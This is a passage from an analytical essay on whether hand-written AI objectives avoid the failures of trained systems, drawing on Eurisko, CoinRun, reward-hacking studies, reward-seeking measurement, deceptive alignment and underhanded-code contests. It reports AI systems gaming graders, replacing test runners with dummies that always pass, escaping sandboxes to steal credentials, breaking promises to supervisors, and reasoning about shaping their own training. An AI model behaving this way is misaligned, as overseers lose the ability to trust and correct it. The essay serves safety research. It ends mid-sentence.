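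In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic instead chose each auction's winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, as some researchers had recommended for classifier systems. These runs never solved puzzles with more than six blocks, even with the counting function. Baum and Durdanovic blamed the loss of property rights, because an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the puzzle by outbidding everyone else. But with so many bidders, a random choice also often passes over the best available move, which alone could ruin a solution hundreds of steps long. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure parasites caused.

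The evidence on creating money is more direct. Baum and Durdanovic report that bugs in their code more than once let programs gain money that nobody had paid them. The system immediately learned to exploit the bugs, and the programs stopped cooperating to solve the puzzles. Baum and Durdanovic give no figures for these runs.

Hayek's success also depended on code that its programs couldn't change. They could look at the blocks, move them and do arithmetic, but they had no instruction for editing the accounts. Lenat had ended up with protected code too, but Hayek's protected rules don't specify what makes a program good, so protecting them doesn't stop the system from developing better programs.

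Eurisko would have been harder to run this way because its rules would have needed an outside source of money. Solving a puzzle can earn a payment, and so could winning a simulated space battle. But nothing outside the program could measure the value of a new conjecture about numbers, so Eurisko's own rules would still have had to set the price. Conserving money would stop programs from taking credit for each other's work, but it wouldn't help if people wrote the wrong reward. If producing 500 gallons of vinegar earned the reward, the programs would still compete to produce it.

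In 2026, *Economy of Minds* extended Hayek to language-model agents, which share one fixed model and differ in their prompts. The same accounting can limit what these agents earn from each other. But they all depend on a trained network, so the defender's second premise no longer applies.

### Cheating by accident

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued that it makes little difference whether a system tries to exploit its score. He imagines a company that chooses its managers by their results in a training programme. Ambitious candidates soon learn to game the exercises. But even if the company could find only candidates who never tried to game anything, some would still happen to behave in ways that earned higher scores than they deserved, and the company would promote those people.

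Wentworth concludes that removing mesa-optimizers from a training process wouldn't be enough. If the process would reward a scheming optimizer for some behaviour, it would also reward a simple system that behaved the same way by chance. The remedy is a score that no possible candidate can exploit, which is harder to design than it sounds. H59 supports this part of his argument because it reached 999 without understanding anything, and a rule that understood Eurisko's ratings could hardly have done better.

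One critic compared the remedy to telling programmers to write correct software. Wentworth agreed that this was a weakness in his phrasing. Another objection is that people can't check a score on every case. In the red-door mazes, they would have to think of including a blue door before they could notice a problem. Wentworth counts a poor choice of training examples as part of the outer problem, because a score has no definite meaning until someone says which cases it applies to. This makes his position consistent but moves most of what other people call inner misalignment into the outer category.

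He gives a reason to care about mesa-optimizers anyway. No training process tries every possible system, so it matters how common the different kinds of cheat are. If most systems that seriously exploit a score do so by searching for exploits, preventing learned search would remove much of the danger. Eurisko produced at least one serious cheat without learned search, but we can't tell from a single case which kind is more common.

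### Agents inside an ideal predictor

The researcher Abram Demski disagrees with Wentworth about what counts as inner misalignment, and his main example, Solomonoff induction, contains no neural network. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computer program and rejects those that contradict the data so far. It gives each remaining program of length L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. It can't run on a real computer because there are infinitely many programs to check, but its definition takes only a few lines and involves no training.

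Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that some of these programs might simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants. The inhabitants might work out that somebody was using their world to make predictions. They could predict correctly for a long time to keep their program's weight, then give a false answer when it would benefit them.

Suppose an honest program is 100 bits long, a program containing such a world is 90 bits long, and both have fitted all the data so far. The second has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the first. If these are the only two programs left and they disagree about the next bit, the predictor will give the dishonest program's answer a probability of 99.9%. It will drop that program as soon as it receives the actual bit, but the false answer might already have caused harm.

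If this is possible, people could write every line of a system and still get goals that nobody wrote, because the system considers programs that contain them. Wentworth would call this an outer problem, because the designers chose the weights and even a perfect calculation with those weights gives a bad result. Demski agrees that they chose badly but thinks the problem deserves separate treatment. People usually judge such weights by their average error, but here they have to worry about rare, disastrous errors chosen by something inside the calculation. He also sees no reason why a problem can't be both inner and outer.

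That last point seems right for H59 too, although the rest of the comparison is weak. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction to see whether such programs win, and the claim that one of them would be shorter than the honest program is only a guess. Demski's example is therefore a reason to doubt that the second premise always holds, but it doesn't show that any practical hand-built program has been an exception.

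### Writing the search by hand

Defenders of hand-built AI sometimes propose a compromise in which engineers train parts of a system but write its search themselves. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might make a hidden, learned search less likely. They give a simple model of when training would produce one:

x_best = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the total effort that training puts into finding a good system, and N is the number of different situations the system has to handle. The system does an amount of search x in each situation, and building that ability takes f(x) of the training effort. The rest goes into preparing ready-made responses and has to be divided among all N situations.

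Suppose f(x) = x² and P is 10,000. If N is the number of situations, the best value of x is then N/2, as long as f(x) does not exceed P. Training should therefore produce a small search, with x = 5, for 10 situations and a larger one, with x = 50, for 100. A learned search is more useful when the task is more varied, while a few fixed rules can be enough for a program that only plays noughts and crosses.

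The model has no term for a search that engineers supply. If their search added a fixed amount to the total, the best value of x would stay the same. The compromise therefore helps only if having one search makes the other less useful. This is plausible in chess, where a program that already examines millions of positions probably gains little from a second search inside its evaluation function.

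Eurisko's low ratings for general methods like hill climbing fit this idea. Lenat had written the main search into the program's control loop, so a rule that ran its own search added little and used more computing time, and the program counted wasted time against a unit. Hubinger and colleagues also expected that penalizing computing time would discourage mesa-optimizers. But H59 didn't need to search, so neither the control loop nor the time penalty kept it from reaching the top of the ratings.

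Hubinger and colleagues describe a version of the compromise in which the learned part supplies the objective and the hand-written part searches for ways to achieve it. This gives engineers some control, because they know where the objective is and can examine it or train it directly. If a network had learned both the objective and the search, they would first have to find the objective among millions of numbers. But the hybrid system pursues a learned goal by design, so its builders have given up the second premise.

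### Where the argument holds

The escape argument works for fixed-rule systems such as MYCIN and XCON, because people wrote all of their rules and nothing in them could acquire a goal that nobody had written.

The argument also works for many score-searching systems. A candidate such as a chess move or a list of foods can't pursue a goal, so the only goal in the system is the written objective. The argument can fail when the candidates are programs. GenProg's patches rearranged a few existing statements and were very unlikely to contain a new search. But a language model that writes candidates for a fixed scoring program can easily write one that runs its own search for something the scoring program doesn't measure. The second premise would then be false of the system as a whole, even though the scoring program was still hand-built.

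The second premise is not guaranteed to hold for self-revising systems. Nobody has shown that Eurisko ever contained a rule with its own goal, and H59 was not one. But Eurisko's designer had not written all of its rules, and he could learn what the new ones did only by examining them after the program had promoted them.

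## Failures that need a learned objective

Trained systems can fail in the same ways as Dantzig's diet program and GenProg, but they can also fail in ways that hand-built systems can't, because training determines what they pursue.

Hand-building prevents these failures when the system uses the written objective to choose each action. A planner that compares its options against the objective every time it acts has no learned goal that could differ from it. If the objective is only the score used to train a network, the network can learn to pursue something else.

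### Goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal that earned about the same score in training as the intended one. The maze with red doors was an imaginary example. Researchers have produced a real one in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to get past monsters and lava to collect a coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent started at the left of each level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in a random reachable place, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They classed runs in which an agent died or got stuck as failures of ability and counted them separately.

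*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 generated levels. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and when it passed the coin, it kept moving to the right. It collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid hazards.

More varied training helped. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. But someone has to think of moving the coin, and in a larger system many more things might happen to coincide with success.

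*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how such things spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if z is 1 for answers that have some trait and 0 for the rest, and w is the weight that a round of training gives each answer, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things vary together. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and training doubles their weight. If 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones begin with a compliment, the covariance is 0.05 and the average weight is 1.5. Compliments therefore rise from 50% to about 53% of answers in one round, although the score ignores them.

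The experiment used a small policy with a fixed list of possible actions. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, not on the trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes. This shows that a correct score is not enough to prevent training from changing a trait it doesn't reward, though such a small system can't show how often this happens in large models.

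CoinRun's score was also correct, since the agent earned a reward only for getting the coin. A planner that chose its moves using this score, with the coin's position as a variable in its code, would go to the coin wherever it was. So a fixed written objective removes goal misgeneralization as long as the program can detect when the objective is met. That is easy in a video game, but in a real room someone would have to write code that recognizes a coin or train a network to do it.

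### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Researchers usually use the term "reward hacking" for specification gaming by a trained system. Training that rewards a model for cheating on one kind of task can also make it behave worse on other tasks, even though nobody rewarded it for behaving badly there. This can happen only if the model uses some of the same learned mechanisms for both kinds of task.

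The best-known evidence is a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Yudelson and Ivanov summarize it alongside their own experiments in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The Anthropic team gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training runs. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work.

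Three measures reduced the spread: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there. It is surprising that inoculation prompting works, because the model still cheats. This suggests that a model learns something different from breaking a rule than from doing the same thing with permission.

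Richard Qi and three colleagues at Anthropic later tried this on a larger scale in *training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 production tasks they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it carried on after describing the target as real. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader.

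Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack, so the training is a plausible cause. But the trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no high-scoring way to misbehave, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. They had also chosen tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

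Yudelson and Ivanov found much less spread. They trained two models with freely available weights, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks where cheating was possible. Unlike MacDiarmid's team, they didn't give the models any documents about cheating, but both models still learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

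On the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, however, both models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed a test about disrupting a monitor, as it had before the training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to produce broader misconduct by telling a model that cheating was completely unacceptable while still rewarding it for cheating, but this made almost no difference. They think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition, though they allow that their training may have been too weak or too narrow. The UK AI Security Institute got intermediate results when it tried to reproduce the Anthropic study. Its models cheated consistently, but their misalignment scores were only about 4% to 12% in the best cases.

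The results agree better than they first seem to, because the large Anthropic model misbehaved in pursuit of a score, and the two smaller models also sought rewards more often in new tasks, especially coding ones. There is good evidence that cheating can spread to other ways of getting a high score, but weaker evidence that it produces general malice. The difference may depend on the documents.

Shared numbers inside a network make both kinds of spread possible. As a simplified example, suppose a model's tendency to cheat at coding is a + s and its tendency to deceive a supervisor is b + s, where s is shared. Both sums are log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the behaviour occurs, and both start at −4, or a chance of about 2%. Training on coding raises a and s by 2 each. The chance of cheating rises to 50%, and the chance of deceiving the supervisor rises to about 12%, although no training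 task involved a supervisor.

If training had changed a by 4 and left s alone, the model would have learned to cheat at coding without becoming more deceptive. Engineers don't choose how much two behaviours share, and they can't easily find out in a model with millions or billions of numbers.

Eurisko, by contrast, stored each rule separately. Raising H59's Worth gave H59 more influence but did not change the code of any other rule. H59 could have made the program worse at everything by adding its name to more lists and taking computing time from better rules. But it could not have made the rules for designing fleets sabotage those fleets. Eurisko would have had to generate another rule to do that, and the simulated battles would have counted against that rule.

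Eurisko could also make variants of a highly rated rule, so a method of cheating could have passed to H59's descendants. Each variant would still have been a separate piece of code that did only what was written in it.

A planner with a fixed written goal is also safe from this kind of spread, because finding a loophole in one task doesn't change its goal in the next. But it will use any loophole it can find from the start, without having to learn from experience that cheating works.

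### Seeking the grader's approval

A trained model may also learn to aim directly at whatever its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. By that paper's definition, a model has to represent the grader in some way and act on its beliefs about the grader. H59 doesn't meet this definition, because it got a high rating without representing how Eurisko calculated ratings.

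Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves just like one whose goal is to help the user, as long as the grader rewards helping. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party liked, so they contained no model behavior to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks.

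If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

where logit converts a rate into log-odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict between the grader and the users is essential. In an earlier version that described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others agreed, so following the grader could have been a way of helping the user.

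The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it found that a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little.

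In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then complete a task that required it. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives how often each copy broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
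|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late model often broke its promise even before it read any documents. It did so about as often when it believed the grader wanted finished tasks, but almost never when it believed the grader wanted honesty. So the model could keep promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

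Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120b but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which suggests that the models had also learned a more general tendency.

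The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model would be weak evidence that none exists. Still, they checked several other explanations, such as later models learning better from documents, and none accounted for the change.

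Reward-seeking works on so many tasks that training might favour it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks. *Physics of RL* found the same pattern in an earlier toy model, where enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at first.

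A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model can do each task either with a trick that works only on that task or by working out what the grader rewards. Each success adds 0.01 to the log-odds of using the same approach again. Over training, working out what the grader rewards succeeds 1,200 times, and the tricks together also succeed 1,200 times, split evenly across the tasks. Working out what the grader rewards is unfamiliar at first, so its log-odds start 10 points behind each trick's. It gains 12 points, which puts it 2 points above where the tricks started. With two tasks, each trick gains 6 points and stays ahead. With 100 tasks, each trick gains only 0.12 points and falls behind.

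Varying the training can prevent only some learned goals from going wrong. Scattering the coins worked in CoinRun because it separated the coin from the right-hand wall. But no arrangement of training tasks separates doing what the grader rewards from getting a high reward. Even if the grader always rewarded the intended behaviour, a model seeking reward would score the same as one pursuing the intended goal.

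A hand-written objective prevents reward-seeking only if the engineers don't make the reward itself the goal. Ring and Orseau made it the goal for one of their imagined agents with a delusion box.

### Behaving well in training to protect a goal

Deceptive alignment is the most troubling of these possibilities. A deceptively aligned system has a different goal from the one its training score measures. It behaves well during training so that training won't change its own goal, then pursues that goal afterwards.

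Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment in 2019 and listed three conditions for it. The system's goal has to extend beyond the current round of training. The system has to know, at least roughly, that training is selecting it and what for. It also has to expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

An example with invented numbers shows why the longer-term goal matters. Suppose a system could gain 1 point towards its own goal by misbehaving now, after which training would remove that goal. If it behaves well, it has a 10% chance of keeping the goal and pursuing it on 1,000 unsupervised tasks worth 1 point each, for an expected gain of 100 points. A system that cares only about the current task would take the 1 point. The large Anthropic model trained to cheat seems to have been like this, since Richard Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sought reward beyond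 the task it was doing.

In October 2026, two Apollo researchers reported seeing some of the reasoning that deceptive alignment would require. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts of standard tests in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considered how its actions might affect future training. For example, it might reason that a harmful action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. Nobody had asked it to think about this, and the tasks did not mention training or future models.

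Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. Their best guess is that it developed from reward-seeking and from elaborate reasoning about tests and graders, which researchers call metagaming. By the end of one capabilities-focused run, OpenAI had seen so much metagaming that it was sometimes hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

The transcripts show that a current model can reason, without prompting, that its behaviour will shape its successors. They don't show that GLM-5.3 has a hidden goal. In the published examples, it seems to have been protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. The examples come from tests, not training, so they don't show that this reasoning ever helped a goal survive. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always explain what it does. But reasoning of this kind could protect a bad goal, and then the model's good behaviour would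 be poor evidence of what it was aiming for.

A fixed written goal would remove the original reason for this deception, because training couldn't change the goal. The operators could still rewrite it, and a planner that expected this might behave well while they were watching, for the same reason that it might disable its off switch. The problem would be smaller, though, because anyone could read the goal and know what the planner was trying to protect, even if it hid its plans.

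### Written goals and outdated rules

Eurisko's rules could also stop working when conditions changed. The 1982 ban on repairs made its unhittable ship almost worthless, so a rule to include one in every fleet would have done little good that year. This looks like the CoinRun failure, since both programs had learned something that worked only in the conditions where they learned it.

Unlike an agent trained on CoinRun, Eurisko could still check its rules against a written test of success. It could simulate battles under the game's new rules, identify which of its own old rules now produced losing fleets, and lower their ratings. The CoinRun agent doesn't use the coin score while it plays, so even if it runs past the coin in every level, its behaviour won't change unless someone resumes the training.

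Eurisko's test helped only because Lenat could update the simulation. If he had left the old repair rule in it, the program would have kept recommending the old ship. A fixed written goal therefore reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The program won't start pursuing something other than victory, but it can still be wrong about how to win.

The distinction between a hand-built and a learned objective was less clear in mathematics, where Eurisko's own heuristics helped decide which concepts were interesting. If the program had promoted a heuristic that overrated some kind of concept, its standard for judging concepts could have changed. That standard would have been closer to a learned objective, even though people could still have read the heuristic.

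### Written search with a learned evaluator

Many game programs now combine the two approaches. In 2020, Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, added a small neural network for scoring positions, and its developers dropped the hand-written evaluation function in 2024. People wrote the search and the rules for deciding who has won, but nobody wrote the criteria the network uses to score positions.

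The change made Stockfish stronger, but a hybrid can also inherit its network's mistakes. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this with KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. They trained an opponent to exploit it, and this opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. It sometimes won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo rated as safe until it was too late to save them.

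KataGo's goal had not changed, because the rules of Go still determined who had won. Only the network's estimate of the chance of winning was wrong. A deep enough search can correct such an error by reaching positions where the loss is obvious, which makes board games a favourable case for hybrids.

In other systems, the network may have to supply the goal as well. Suppose engineers write a planner for CoinRun but can't write code that recognizes the coin, so they train a network to rate how successful a screen looks. If every training level has the coin by the right-hand wall, the network might learn to give its highest ratings to screens with the player beside the wall. On a level with the coin elsewhere, the planner would then go to the wall and ignore the coin. Goal misgeneralization would recur even though every line of the planner is readable. The planner's search could also make the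 problem worse by finding odd screens that the network rates even more highly.

Cheating could spread between tasks in a hybrid if engineers used one network to judge many tasks and kept training it. A flawed score for coding might then change how the network judged honesty. Eurisko's rules prevented this by accident because they were separate. Engineers could prevent it by training a separate network for each task, but each network would have less to learn from.

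Reward-seeking and deceptive alignment would return only if the network could represent its own training. A chess evaluator that receives only a board position has no information about graders or future updates, but a language model that judges plans might have plenty. If that model were deceptively aligned, it could give sensible ratings during training and later favour plans that served its own goal, which the hand-written planner would carry out. Keeping the evaluator small and narrow would avoid this danger, but a network without enough knowledge to represent its own training may also lack the knowledge to judge plans in the wider world.

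## What readable code does for finding and repairing these failures

Readable code might prevent a failure, help people notice one, or help them repair it. In the cases so far, it helped most with repair. Defenders of hand-built AI can concede every failure so far and reply that at least somebody can read the code and fix it, but they would be treating these three benefits as one.

### Preventing, noticing and repairing

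Reading the code prevents a failure only if someone reads the right part in advance and knows what to look for. The ONCOCIN team did this with their rule checker. Nobody did so in time for GenProg's test scripts, although anyone who read the ones for libtiff could have seen how little they checked. Reading his objective would not have helped Dantzig, because the mistake was in his food data.

People usually noticed these failures from a strange result and looked for the cause afterwards:

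| Failure | What people noticed first | What they then found |
|---|---|---|
| H59 | A new rule with a rating of 999 | The rule added its name to other rules' discoveries |
| Dantzig's first menu | 500 gallons of vinegar | The food data listed vinegar as containing no water |
| GenProg's deleted answer file | Many perfect scores at once | One candidate had deleted the correct output |
| XCON and incomplete orders | A factory manager's complaint | The rules added parts that the factory wanted to ask the customer about |

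H59 is the most telling of these cases because Lenat and his colleagues had to watch the rule run as well as read it. The effect of adding a name to a list depends on when the rule runs and how another part of the program uses the list, so the instruction looks harmless by itself.

Eurisko's design did help expose some other faults. Because Lenat had stored the program's control loop in the same readable format as everything else, a user could ask what a running function was for, why the program had called it and how long it usually took. The program could also check its own expectations, such as that each rule's quick relevance test would take less time than its slower test. When a machine-made rule violated this expectation, the program could detect and correct the error, which Lenat says happened many times. H59 would have passed such checks because neither its speed nor its results looked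 wrong.

Once people understand a failure, readable code makes it much easier to repair. Lenat could describe in one sentence what H59 did, and he knew which records it changed. In another case, Eurisko tried putting the fast test EQ in front of the slower test EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, this saved time, because a small bug in the Lisp system made EQUAL needlessly slow when it compared an object with itself. The bug was fixed almost at once. The researchers who trained the CoinRun agent also knew what was wrong with it, but there was no line of code to correct, so they could only train an agent on different levels and test it again.

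An exact repair of one fault does not make the rest of the rules sound. The organizers of the Traveller tournament could read their own rules, and they closed the loopholes Eurisko had used in 1981. Lenat writes that the new rules allowed different interactions, which helped Eurisko win again. For 1983 the organizers planned to ban fuel tanks that ships could drop. Lenat thought any hundred-page model of the real world was bound to have rough edges. Each year, the organizers fixed only those that someone had already exploited.

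### What protected code could stop

Two invented rules show how much Lenat's own repair, protecting some of Eurisko's code from its rules, could achieve.

The first, Booster, finds the function that assigns credit and tries to change it so that Booster gets ten times as much as any other rule. If that function is protected and Booster has no other way to reach it, the change fails and Booster gains nothing.

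The other rule, Splitter, waits for a highly rated conjecture and restates it for special cases. When Eurisko conjectures that every square number has an odd number of divisors, Splitter adds the same claim about even squares, odd squares and squares above 100. These conjectures are all true, and Splitter really did produce them. Suppose they inherit high ratings from the concepts they mention. With the invented reward used earlier, in which each success moves a rule a tenth of the way to 1000, forty such conjectures would raise Splitter's rating to

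1000 − 500 × 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 993

Protecting the code ensures only that the program calculates the score as written. Splitter changes no code and makes no false records, so it would still receive full credit. To stop it, Lenat would have to change what the score measures, for example by giving no credit for a conjecture that follows from an existing one.

H59 falls between these two, because it changed a record and left the code alone. Lenat could not simply have locked the list of discoverers, because rules that made real discoveries had to be added to it. The protected code would have had to add the names itself, using its own log of which rule was running when each conjecture appeared, so that H59's instruction to add a name would have failed.

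A person also has to correct any mistake in the protected part, because the program can't. Splitter would be easy to edit, but Lenat would have to notice the problem first, and a rule that produces true conjectures looks less suspicious than one that produces none.

### Code that passes review

Eurisko's rules were short, and nobody had designed them to mislead a reader. The Underhanded C Contest, which ran in most years between 2005 and 2015, asked for deliberately misleading programs in the language C. Entries had to look as clear and innocent as possible but secretly do something wrong, such as miscount votes or skim money from payments. An entry scored higher if its fault could pass for a beginner's mistake. The judges described one runner-up, a 71-line program that misrouted airline luggage, as "extremely readable C code".

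Wheeler (2020) describes the trick behind the 2015 winner in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*. One file redefined a type of number to take up eight bytes of memory instead of four. Some parts of the program used this file and others didn't, so one part passed a list of eight-byte numbers to another that read them as four-byte numbers. Every second value then came out as zero. Someone who read either part alone would have found nothing wrong.

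Wheeler also studied 40 programs from a 2004 contest in which entrants wrote vote counters that miscounted, some only on election day. He knew the programs were malicious and had the organizer's notes on how they miscounted, but he still found some faults hard to locate. For four entries, the notes were wrong or misleading, or the published code did not contain the attack.

Wheeler chose five simple countermeasures, including compiler warnings, a check for misuse of memory, and a ban on names with letters that look like digits. By his count, at least one of them would catch 30 of the 40 programs. A compiler bug let one more through, and he judged that six of the other nine would look suspicious to a reviewer. One of the remaining three checked twice for a lowercase "n" when it should have checked for both "n" and "N". Wheeler acknowledges that he picked the countermeasures after seeing the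 programs, so they would probably catch a smaller share of new ones.

A search has no intention of fooling a reviewer, but it can produce the same result. If engineers discard every candidate that a reviewer rejects, the faults that remain are the ones the reviewer can't see. Suppose that 1% of candidate programs have a fault that puts them at the top of the scores, and that reviewers miss 7.5% of these faults, the share that was left in Wheeler's sample. Among 1,000 candidates, about ten are faulty, and the chance that at least one passes review is

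1 − 0.925¹⁰ ≈ 54%

With 10,000 candidates, the chance is over 99.9%. Review therefore works much better on a few programs that people wrote in good faith than on the winner of a large search.

### Programs too large to read

Size makes review harder even when no fault is hidden. One person could read all 6,200 of XCON's rules, but many faults depend on how two rules interact, and there are about 19 million pairs. The rules also changed so often that a review would soon have been out of date.

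AI has made the problem more pressing by making code quick to write. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and argues that people's ability to check it has not kept up. The plan gives a more modest example, in which an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote a 16,000-line toolkit for biological data on its own. The job would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

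At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need 80 hours to read that toolkit once. If a model produced a similar one every working day, ten people would have to read full time to keep up. This rough arithmetic supports Ammann's claim, but the claim is the premise of a funding programme, not a measurement of how well people review AI-written code.

### Constructability

In 2024 Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed using AI's programming skill to make AI readable, an idea they called constructability. Language models would write an AI system as ordinary code, one pull request at a time. Other programmers or programs would review and test each of these proposed changes before it became part of the software. At first, small neural networks could handle narrow jobs, with plain code combining their results. Gédéon and Segerie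 prefer many specialized systems to a single general one, so a household robot might have one program for washing dishes and another for walking the dog.

Gédéon and Segerie's main precedent is the chess engine Stockfish before it had a neural network. It already played far better than any human, and an automatic system tested proposed changes to it. Over the period they consider, it gained more than 700 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, while its code stayed about the same length. A player with a 700-point advantage should score about 98% against the weaker one. So a program can improve greatly without becoming too long to read.

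However, chess suits this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, and developers can test a change by having two versions play each other thousands of times. Stockfish also became stronger when its developers added a neural network. Gédéon and Segerie think their proposal hinges on whether plain code can match networks at tasks like Go or language, which they regard as an open question.

They offer a rough calculation to show that it might. Someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, these would take 100 million lines, about the size they give for Apple's macOS. But this estimates only the code's length, and people can't write down everything they know. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists the related idea of turning learned algorithms into verified code, gives an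 example. A physicist could program a method they had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method they use to recognize their mother. Reading 100 million lines once, at 200 an hour, would also take one person about 250 years of full-time work.

Gédéon and Segerie tested the idea on photographs of one kind of flower from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They had a language model describe how an object's parts fit together, such as petals and a central disk forming a flower head. They then divided the photographs into segments and trained small networks to recognize the parts. The resulting system told flowers from other things with 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for ordinary deep learning with a small network. (A comment on the page gives 79%, perhaps from another version.) Guessing would score 50%, since half of the test images showed the flower.

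The system therefore made about three times as many mistakes as the ordinary network, and it was only partly readable. A reader can see that it looks for petals, but not how its petal network recognizes them. If most of the petals in the training photographs had green leaves behind them, that network might have learned to look for green.

Gédéon and Segerie think developers could avoid both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization by reorganizing the code, having a language model explain its heuristics, and simulating the system's behaviour. This is convincing for their example, the CoinRun failure. A reviewer would see an instruction to move right and no mention of a coin, and a simulation with the coin somewhere else would confirm the problem. It is less convincing when the objective itself is wrong. A language model could have explained every line of Dantzig's program correctly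 without mentioning vinegar, and a simulation of the diet would have used the same food data.

One reader, citing the Underhanded C Contest, objected that malicious code can look like code with an innocent bug. A reviewer who wanted to exclude all malice would therefore have to exclude all bugs, and no program can detect every possible bug in every other program. The same reader suggested allowing only code that is easy to check. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for instance, has rules for C that require a checkable limit on almost every loop and forbid both recursion and allocating memory after a program has started its task. Such restrictions would make review far more reliable, but they would also exclude a program like Eurisko, which kept creating new rules as it ran.

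Constructability has made little visible progress since 2024. Segerie and Gédéon presented it in a talk, *Constructability* (2026), in an online seminar series on guaranteed safe AI, but no system has yet appeared that does for language or Go what the flower prototype attempted for images.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want people to be able to inspect the standard an AI has to meet, but they don't require the AI itself to be readable. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The evidence can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the chance of harm.

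For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would set a maximum risk. The verifier would have to establish that a requested sequence's risk was below this maximum before the machine made it.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Likewise, it may be easier to describe how some part of the world works than to write a readable AI that acts well in it. Checking a finished proof is also far easier than finding one, and can take only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People would have to understand that code, but not the AI or the proof.

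They would still have to get the other two components right. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the resulting guarantee as

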